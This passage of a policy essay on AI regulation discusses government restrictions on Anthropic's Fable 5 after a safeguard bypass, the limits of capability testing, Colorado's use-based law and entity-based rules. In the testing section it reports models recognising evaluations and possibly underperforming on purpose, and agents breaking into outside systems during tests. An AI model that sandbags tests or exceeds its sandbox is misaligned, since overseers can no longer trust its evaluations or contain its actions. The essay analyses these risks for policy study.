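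Both provisions concern exports, and it isn't clear that letting someone use a model remotely counts as exporting it. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never receives the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The letter also covered all foreign nationals, although the regulation on military intelligence applies to specific countries, such as China and Russia.

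The department's best reply is probably that foreign companies could use the model's answers for distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, finds this unconvincing. People can also reverse-engineer a finished program, but the regulations don't count it as an export when a company gives a foreign national in the United States a program without its source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June.

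The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models, warn it promptly about serious bypasses, and provide computing power for joint research.

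Fable 5 was as capable on 1 July as it had been on 12 June. The government acted because a safeguard had failed, and relented after Anthropic improved it. In the EU, by contrast, safeguards don't affect whether the rules cover a model. A rule triggered by any failed safeguard would be very broad, because every developer's safeguards have weaknesses. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

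The company does think the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It has also proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily people could find it. These criteria would have given the two sides something specific to argue about in June. If weaker models could do the same work, Amazon's bypass would have scored low on the first measure.

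### What happened after the deadline

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August, and a White House official said they had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House briefed companies on the framework on 4 August but decided not to publish it, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Companies that weren't invited could not see it. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the briefing, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

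The legal group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for documents about the framework, its participants and its legal authority (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In late August a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The public therefore doesn't know where the threshold is or which models have crossed it.

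The framework is formally voluntary, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that companies tend to be expected to join such arrangements once most of their industry has. The restriction on Anthropic's models gives developers another reason to cooperate. It showed that the government could take a model off the market within hours, so a company that stays out of the framework can't be confident that the government will leave its models alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the restriction and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

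### What a test can miss

Tests of an AI model's abilities give much less consistent results than tests for lead in children's products, which should come out about the same whoever runs them.

Capability tests also can't begin until there is a model to test. Testing partly trained copies helps reduce the delay, as does the order's provision for models under development. But a capable model can do damage before testing is finished. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an investigation METR published in August 2026.

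Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model can break into a type of network on 2% of its attempts. If testers let it try ten times, there is an 82% chance that it will fail every time, and they may well report that it lacks the ability. An attacker who lets it try 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. More attempts cost money, and a company has little reason to pay for them if a success would bring expensive duties.

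The same is true of testing safeguards. Anthropic, the US and British governments and several outside groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Three days after the release, the US government acted on a bypass found by Amazon's researchers.

Tools and later training can also change the result. A model that fails a hacking test on its own may pass when somebody gives it a program for scanning networks or lets several copies divide the work. A test on release day is therefore weak evidence of what the same model will be able to do a year later, after users have built better software around it.

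A developer can also lower a model's score by changing its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

If a law had set its threshold at 85% on that test, removing the material would have exempted the model. That may have been the right result, since the filtered model is somewhat worse at hacking and a regulator would want developers to make such changes. But 81% is still a very high score, presumably because much hacking skill comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot had no reason to remove. The company published the model's weights in November, so an attacker could try to restore the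 missing knowledge with further training. For an open-weight model, it would make more sense to test a copy that experts have trained to hack.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine how a model behaves rather than how skilled it is, but a model that recognises a test of its skills could do badly on purpose. A low score would then be little evidence that the model lacks the skill.

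Testers have a partial answer to this. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations of the task often made the models use the ability without the password. This is encouraging, but the researchers had trained their models to hide the ability in a simple way, and a much more capable model might be harder to catch.

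Nearly all these problems make a model look weaker than it is. The main exception is when the test questions were in the model's training data. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a model needs safeguards, but a low score is poor evidence that it doesn't. A regulator could reasonably use capability tests to cover models that fall below a compute threshold, but should be more careful about using them to exempt models above it. A law could also set a minimum testing effort, such as the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of extra training, and require new tests after major changes.

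### Secret tests and public criteria

There are good reasons to keep some of a test secret. Developers who know the exact questions can train a model to get them wrong while leaving the underlying skill mostly intact. The questions may also be dangerous to publish, since a realistic test of cyberattack skills might describe real flaws that nobody has fixed.

Secrecy makes it hard for developers to plan, though. Ropes & Gray points out that a company may not know in advance whether its model meets a classified standard. Foreign developers may also be unwilling to hand a model to an American spy agency, and their governments may object.

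Outsiders can't check the government's work either. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that people may suspect favouritism when a model passes and political motives when one fails. Londoño accepts that some test details should stay classified, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria.

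That distinction seems right. Driving examiners publish the skills candidates must show, but needn't announce the exact route. Similarly, the government could publish a description of the ability it cares about, like those in OpenAI's framework, along with the number of attempts and the tools it allows, and keep the actual tasks secret. Developers could still make their models worse at hacking in general, as Moonshot did, but that would be a benefit of the rule rather than a way around it.

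The order also makes the NSA director responsible for both setting the threshold and deciding which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evidence independently. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and their staff can already work with classified material. The paper also suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for trusted partners. These changes would slow reviews a little, but they would give somebody outside the NSA a chance to notice a flawed test.

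### Amodei's plan for a law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a mandatory system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

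The plan would fix some weaknesses in the June order. Developers couldn't decline to take part. Evaluators inside a company could watch a model develop over several months and more easily tell whether the company's own tests were half-hearted.

Other parts of it would be hard to base on capability tests. To block a training run, the government would have to rely on forecasts, planned compute or the abilities of the previous model. The waiting period also requires a way to decide when a model is "much stronger", and a developer in a hurry would have a reason to make the improvement look small.

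David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic can afford inspectors and long risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can. The problem would be serious if the law used a fixed capability threshold, because small companies would reach today's frontier within a few years and then face duties designed for the largest ones. A threshold that rose with the leading models would mostly avoid this.

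The objection applies at least as well to the present arrangement. Under the June order, officials and a few large companies discuss unpublished rules in private and choose together who gets early access to the strongest models. A start-up can't do much about these rules because it isn't allowed to see them, whereas it could read a statute, object to it and challenge it in court.

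## Rules on how AI is used: Colorado and the case against regulating models

In May 2024 Colorado passed an AI law whose main duties depended on what people used a system to decide. It had no compute threshold or capability test. The law treated a small scoring program and the largest language model the same if a bank used them to decide on loans.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a "consequential decision" as one that significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. The bar for a substantial factor was low, since the system's output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing it.

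The law put duties on developers and on "deployers", the businesses that use a system. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which meant unlawful treatment or effects based on characteristics such as age, race or disability. Developers also had to tell their customers about training data, known limitations and tests for bias. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and tell people when a system was in use. A company that met these specific requirements would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

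Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

### Why the 2024 law never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Many people in the technology industry feared that its requirements would lead companies to avoid Colorado, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes. Legislators couldn't agree on a rewrite at a special session in August 2025, so they postponed the law to 30 June 2026.

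Pressure also came from outside the state. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025 that singled out Colorado's. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, alleging that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026)). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement law based on the recommendations of a bipartisan committee (Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026)).

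Because the 2024 law never applied to anybody, there is no record of what it would have cost or whether it would have reduced discrimination. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)).

### One hiring tool under both laws

Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, using their application forms and recorded interviews. A Denver hotel group with 400 employees gets 300 applications, and its recruiter meets only the 20 people with the highest scores. Both versions of the law cover the program, but they impose very different duties. The table compares the 2024 law with its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

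| Situation | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| The software company sells the program | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and tell customers about training data, limitations and bias tests | Tell customers about intended uses, types of training data, limitations and how a person should review the scores |
| The hotel group starts using it | Take reasonable care, run a risk programme, assess the impact every year and notify applicants | Notify applicants, for which a prominent public notice is enough |
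| The hotel group rejects someone | Give reasons, let the applicant correct data, and offer an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explain the program's role within 30 days, and on request offer correction of data and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Either company finds that the program discriminated | Tell the attorney general within 90 days | No such duty |

The change in the wording on human review could matter. It is nearly always technically feasible for someone to read an application again, but if many of the 280 rejected applicants asked for a review, the hotel group could argue that reviewing them all wasn't commercially reasonable. The new law does at least require the reviewer to be trained, to have the authority to reverse the decision, and to consider the original evidence rather than simply defer to the score.

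The new law also drops the duties aimed most directly at discrimination. Suppose 200 of the applicants are under 40 and 100 are older, and the top 20 scores go to 18 younger people and 2 older ones, success rates of 9% and 2%. A rejected older applicant will learn that the score played a part and can find out what types of data went into it, but not how other applicants did. The hotel group could find the pattern by counting, and the 2024 law would have required it to check at least once a year, but the new law doesn't.

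Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, and the 2026 law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their fault. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. This gives developers some reason to test for bias. But an applicant would have to suspect discrimination before suing, and a single rejection letter gives little evidence of it.

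### A similar trigger with lighter duties

Colorado changed the law's duties much more than the test for when it applies. It dropped legal services from the list of decisions, and an AI system's output must now "materially influence" a decision for the law to apply. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the output must actually affect the outcome, while under the old test it only had to be capable of doing so. If the recruiter read all 300 applications, chose 20 people, and then looked at the scores without changing the list, the 2024 law would probably have applied and the new one probably wouldn't.

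California's own rules on automated decisions start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover a tool only if a business uses its output without human involvement. The hotel group would fall outside the rules if a recruiter understood the scores, analysed them with the other evidence and could overrule them. Colorado has no such automatic exemption. California's rules also exclude businesses with less than about $28 million in annual revenue, unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data, while Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size.

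Whether Colorado's rules apply depends on what somebody actually does with a system, while the EU's high-risk category depends mainly on the system's intended purpose. The agent that turned down three job applicants while clearing a manager's inbox would probably be covered in Colorado, because it made a decision about employment. The manager's company, as the deployer, would have to give the applicants an explanation. If the agent's developer had never marketed or configured it for such decisions, the developer would have no obligations, so the company might have little information to give the applicants.

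The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect, and published a first draft on 11 August (Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The draft covers what employers must tell rejected applicants, who may conduct a human review and which records to keep, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations want stronger rules.

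Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general's office can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### The case for regulating uses

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, compared AI models to electric motors when he opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If lawmakers made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful machine, the manufacturers would close or make motors too weak for most purposes. That might prevent some bombs, but people would also lose blenders and dialysis machines. Ng wants lawmakers to regulate applications of AI instead of the models.

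Frazier and Reddie (2025) use cars to make a similar argument in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*. An experienced driver taking a large Ford pickup down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than an inexperienced teenager driving a small Fiat at 90. They say many common harms, such as bias and false answers, come from models far below any compute threshold. For example, a model trained mainly on English-language records from North American hospitals may do badly in a rural African clinic, and nobody could predict this from its training compute.

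An essay in *IEEE Spectrum* in February 2026 gave two more reasons not to license models. The first is that once a model's weights are public, anybody can copy the file, and a government can't enforce a licence against thousands of anonymous people abroad. A bank or hospital that uses the model is easier to find, has something to lose and often has a regulator already. The second reason is that American law protects the publication of code and model weights as speech, so courts might strike down a licensing law.

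Rules on use also don't need revising when training methods improve. A law against discriminatory hiring applies whether an employer uses a person, a simple formula or a language model to choose among applicants. It doesn't restrict research, and it puts the duty on the business that knows who the applicants are and can change the decision.

The hotel group's results depend partly on how the recruiter uses the scores, which is a strong argument for regulating AI in hiring and lending by use.

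The comparisons are less convincing as arguments against any regulation of models. Governments regulate driving, but they also require manufacturers to meet crash-safety standards before selling a car. They also control who can buy explosives. Most buyers want them for quarries or mines, but a few misuses could be disastrous and a seller can't easily tell what a buyer intends. The disagreement is largely about whether a very capable model is more like a motor or more like explosives. That probably depends on what the model can do, which is a reason to test it.

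Frazier and Reddie's own proposal is only partly use-based. They want developers to disclose information about training data so that an industry body or a federal agency can rate models for particular purposes. Training data is part of how a developer makes a model, so this approach is also partly process-based. They also accept that a compute threshold could trigger closer scrutiny of a model's data and intended uses.

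The point about copying is right for models that are already public. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, which makes checks before publication more important. Many of the strongest models are not public, so their developers can still control access.

The legal argument is uncertain. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People can't read a model's billions of numerical weights in the same way, so a court might treat them differently. The protection also has limits. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A duty to test a model or report accidents should be easier to defend than a licence, because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

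### What rules on use leave out

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use-based rules can burden thousands of businesses that develop no AI. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a bill similar to Colorado's 2024 law. If 2,000 employers bought the same hiring program and each spent 40 hours a year on an impact assessment, together they would spend 80,000 hours a year, equivalent to about 40 full-time jobs, largely on describing the same software. Texas legislators passed a much narrower law in 2025, which mostly prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to cause certain harms.

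The example is a better argument against particular duties than against the trigger. Some of the work isn't wasted, because a program can be fair to one employer's applicants and unfair to another's. The software company could do the part that is the same for every employer once, and Colorado's 2024 law required developers to supply much of the necessary information. The 2026 law keeps nearly the same trigger but requires no impact assessments.

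A harder problem is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for lawmakers to list. Colorado's list covers a chatbot that ranks tenants, but not one that encourages a teenager to harm himself, because that isn't a decision about housing, work or anything else on the list. In 2026 the state passed a separate law that requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence. Legislators can keep adding laws like this when they notice new harms, which is good enough for many harms but a bad way to deal with one that could kill thousands of people the first time it happens.

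Models can also cause harm before any customer uses them. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests, as METR (August 2026) and Anthropic (September 2026) reported. The developers ran the tests themselves, so a law on hiring, lending or chatbots would not have covered them.

Supporters of use-based rules could point out that testing is a use too, and that a developer whose model damages another company's computers may be liable under existing law. The prospect of a lawsuit should make developers more careful, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, which could be more than the developer can pay for. A rule about isolating models during tests would apply before any damage, but it would be a rule on development.

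### A federal line between development and use

A draft bill in Congress would use the same distinction to divide regulation between the federal government and the states. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, it would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models for three years. States would keep their laws on the use and deployment of AI, and general laws such as those on fraud or negligence.

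The draft would replace state rules on frontier models with federal ones. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and imposes similar duties to publish safety information and report incidents. Developers with over $500 million in revenue would also need an independent audit within a year of the law's enactment and every six months after that, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The auditors would need a federal licence.

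The federal rules would cover less than the ban on state rules. The ban applies to laws on developing any AI model, but the federal duties apply only to companies that have more than $50 million in revenue and train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company with $20 million in revenue trains a model on virus DNA with 10^24 operations. The draft's frontier rules would not apply to it, and a state couldn't pass a law specifically about how it trains the model. The state could still regulate how the company offers the finished model to customers, but that would be too late if someone stole the model before the company offered it.

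It is also hard to say which state laws are about development. One could classify a law by its trigger or by what it makes a company do, and the results differ:

| State rule | Classified by trigger | Classified by duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk | Barred | Partly barred, since the plan covers both development and use |
| California's SB 53: report critical safety incidents | Barred | Probably kept for incidents after release |
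| Colorado's 2026 law: explain a rejection to a job applicant | Kept | Kept |
| Colorado's 2026 law: describe the training data to employers | Kept | Possibly barred |
| Colorado's chatbot law: have a protocol for suicide and self-harm | Kept | Kept if the operator can comply with a filter, less clear if it must retrain the model |

The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to have its greatest effect on the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. That fits a classification by trigger, since those laws cover models based on their training compute. But the Forum warns that many state laws don't clearly separate development from deployment. A chatbot law could count as regulating either one if it required changes to how a company trains, tests or designs the model before release. The draft could prevent some lawsuits by naming the laws it would override, or by stating whether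 a law is classified by its trigger or by the duty it imposes.

Politicians in both parties have objected to overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to reject it. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn argued that Congress shouldn't block state protections before passing federal ones. Democrats such as Senator Maria Cantwell also fought the moratorium.

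The 2026 draft addresses part of this objection because it includes federal rules, is shorter and exempts laws on how AI is used. People who want states to be able to go further on frontier models still have reason to oppose it. So do companies that mainly want relief from laws like Colorado's, because the draft would leave those laws mostly intact, even though Trump's order had singled out the 2024 version of Colorado's law.

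The sponsors called the draft the start of a national conversation. Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December 2026, so it hasn't displaced any of the state frontier laws.

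## Rules on the developer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose

The state frontier laws and the federal draft reserve their heaviest duties for companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a large enough model. In a July 2025 paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an entity-based rule with no condition about the model. Ball, a policy analyst, wrote the paper before he joined the White House, where he was the lead writer of the administration's AI Action Plan. Ramakrishnan is a law professor. They think compute thresholds measure capability badly and use-based rules burden too many ordinary businesses, so they would regulate the few companies that spend the most on developing advanced AI.

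### A billion dollars of research

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or company that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on covered research and development, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research and development is any activity meant to develop or train advanced models on large, varied datasets, with the aim of producing a model that can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and reason at least about as well as a typical person.

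A company that spends $3 billion on software for self-driving cars would not be covered, because its aim is too narrow, but the law would cover a company that spent $700 million on general-purpose models last year and has budgeted $1.1 billion for this year, possibly before it starts its next training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine the spending test with a test based on models.

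Ball says such spending is easy to audit. Companies track research costs carefully because they are tax-deductible, and if anything they tend to overstate them, according to Wiblin's summary of a September 2025 interview. But tax records don't separate "covered" research from the rest. Suppose a company spends $1.6 billion on chips that both train models and answer customers' requests. The law wouldn't apply if the company assigned 55% of that cost to research, for a total of $880 million, but it would at 65%, or $1.04 billion. As with compute thresholds, the accounting would mostly matter for companies near the threshold.

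### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates drugs mainly one at a time, because developing a drug is slow and the manufacturer rarely does anything after the drug ships that makes it more dangerous. Banks offer their services continuously, and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators therefore supervise the bank as a whole, and the rules often depend on its size.

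An AI model that people use through its developer's servers does seem more like a bank account than a pill. The developer can change the model, its safeguards or its tools at any time, and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards. The comparison is weaker for a model whose weights are public, since the developer no longer controls the copies.

Banking also shows how a size trigger can fail. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest rules until 2018, when Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold, with about $209 billion at the end of 2022. It collapsed the following March, and the government protected all its depositors.

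### Duties that cover the whole company

Some dangers don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. It might also use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the staff and other software involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with one model that is a skilled agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses alone.

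A law aimed at the company could cover all of this without having to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and promptly on major decisions in between.

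Ball and Ramakrishnan mention possible duties ranging from basic disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. One option in between is requiring a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

### Why the trigger should last longer

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers to revise a spending trigger less often than one based on models. The leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the technology, and legislators without technical training can follow those changes. When developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and longer inference, training compute became a worse guide to capability, but the research was still expensive and mostly the same companies did it.

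The idea of a model with fixed weights may also become outdated. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay he published in his newsletter in June 2026, Ball writes that weights might eventually change every hour and differ for every user. A law about models would then have to specify which version it meant, while a law about companies wouldn't. (Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, though OpenAI would be covered under either kind of law.)

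A spending trigger also avoids a problem with capability triggers, which can give companies a reason to test half-heartedly for dangerous abilities. But a fixed sum of money goes out of date too. A company that spent $125 million in 2025 and doubled its spending every year would reach $1 billion in 2028, perhaps while still well behind the leaders. Better methods also reduce the money needed to reach a given ability, just as they reduce the compute needed. A spending trigger is therefore good at following the leading companies, but not at covering everyone who could build a model that helps with a bioweapon.

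### What the states adopted

The paper describes a compromise in which the law uses a model's training compute to determine which developers it covers, but the duties apply to the developer's wider activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this could be a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 is fairly close to it. Ball supported the bill, though he told 80,000 Hours that it unfortunately kept the compute threshold "despite my best efforts".

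The revenue condition has a more practical purpose. It fits the act's findings, which AGORA reproduces and in which legislators said they wanted to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. New York and Illinois use definitions that Latham & Watkins calls materially identical to California's. The two tests work together like this:

| Largest model | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue over $500 million |
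|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations or fewer | No duties | No duties |
| Over 10^26 operations | Basic report at release, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, plus a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and reports on internal use |

Compute determines whether the law applies, and revenue determines how much it requires. A company in the lower left cell needn't assess catastrophic risk or explain how it protects the weights. It also has no official guide to when a modified model needs a new report, because the law leaves that to safety frameworks, which only large developers have to write.

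Even for large developers, the duties are narrower than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a developer's framework has to cover its frontier models, so a smaller model from the same developer can fall outside it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, but the law doesn't mention the theft of training methods.

Illinois comes closer with its yearly audits. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors examine a large developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the safety rules. The auditors can't have a financial interest in the company, and their pay can't depend on what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends assessing risks across a whole organisation and giving auditors extensive non-public information.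 In his June 2026 essay, Ball proposes that private auditors do this work under government licence, much as the federal draft would require.

### Objections to the revenue line

Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the law passed, argues that revenue has nothing to do with risk, since a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is no safer when a small start-up trains it. The article also notes that the law counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI, and that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. A hospital chain that trained its own frontier model would therefore face the full set of duties at once.

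The first point is right, although revenue may be a reasonable guide to which companies can afford a compliance department. The second matters less in practice. Very few hospital chains will spend more than $100 million on a training run when they can license a model, and the law generally doesn't cover a company that only customises somebody else's model.

Brookings reports that critics also worry companies will deliberately stay under the revenue threshold. Splitting a company in two wouldn't work, because the law adds together the revenue of all companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same point about their own proposal, and add that evasion would be obvious with so few companies involved. A developer could still delay sales, but turning away $20 million in revenue to avoid writing a safety framework would rarely make sense.

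The delay in the revenue test seems more serious. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned its first $2 billion in 2027 would have only the lighter duties until January 2028. The sample statute avoids most of this delay by also counting planned spending.

### A laboratory with no revenue

Suppose a laboratory has raised $4 billion from investors and has nothing to sell. It spends $1.5 billion a year on research and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Only its own staff use the model, and they use it to design the next one.

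The sample statute would cover this laboratory, and the company's internal research is what Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to understand better. Under SB 53, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It doesn't have to publish a report, because it hasn't released the model to anyone. It has to report a critical safety incident, but it doesn't have to tell the state how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The federal draft would remove even the duty to report incidents, because of the draft's $50 million revenue minimum.

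If a large technology company controlled the same laboratory, the parent's revenue would count and the full Californian duties would apply, even though the risk would be about the same. California's technology department must consider each year whether "large frontier developer" still describes "well-resourced" developers, and a laboratory with $4 billion is plainly well-resourced. The simplest correction would be to count a developer as large if either its revenue or its research spending exceeds a set amount.

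### A small firm that distils a strong model

A firm with 40 employees might spend $30 million a year and use 2 × 10^25 operations to distil a leading model. Neither the sample statute nor the current state laws would cover the firm, however good the distilled model was at finding security holes.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take this kind of objection more seriously than the one about evasion. They reply that even if dangerous abilities spread widely, the leading companies will still pose special risks, so a law on those companies will be necessary. They accept that it may not be enough, and say they "do not have any very good answer" to the risks from everyone else. If only a handful of smaller firms posed a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lawmakers could write a separate entity-based rule for them. If many did, governments might consider restricting who can possess or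 use strong models, which would threaten personal liberty.

An entity-based law could still help indirectly by requiring the original developer to watch for customers who collect huge numbers of answers for distillation. Distilled models also tend to trail the models they learn from, so good reports from the leading companies would give regulators some warning of what smaller firms will soon be able to build, although that warning wouldn't make the smaller firms add safeguards.

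### A foreign company that publishes its weights

The sample statute doesn't distinguish between American and foreign companies, so its text would cover a Chinese developer that spends more than $1 billion. The state laws also apply to foreign companies, since they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Alibaba, which earns far more than $500 million from online shopping, would be a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model and offered it there.

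In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's latest models were below California's compute threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to manipulate than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A spending test might not do better, because American officials can't inspect a Chinese company's tax returns. Anyone can estimate a model's training compute if the developer publishes its size and the amount of training data, as DeepSeek did for V3. For foreign open-weight models, compute may therefore be easier to check than spending.

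Enforcement is the larger problem. A state can fine a company that has customers or property in the country, but it can't collect a fine from a foreign company that has neither, and it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that restrictions on possessing strong models would work without close international cooperation. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, including by using the best models for defence. In the interview with Wiblin, Ball adds measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring for new diseases. These measures would help no matter who built the model, but they don't regulate its developer.

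### Leicht's argument for regulating inputs

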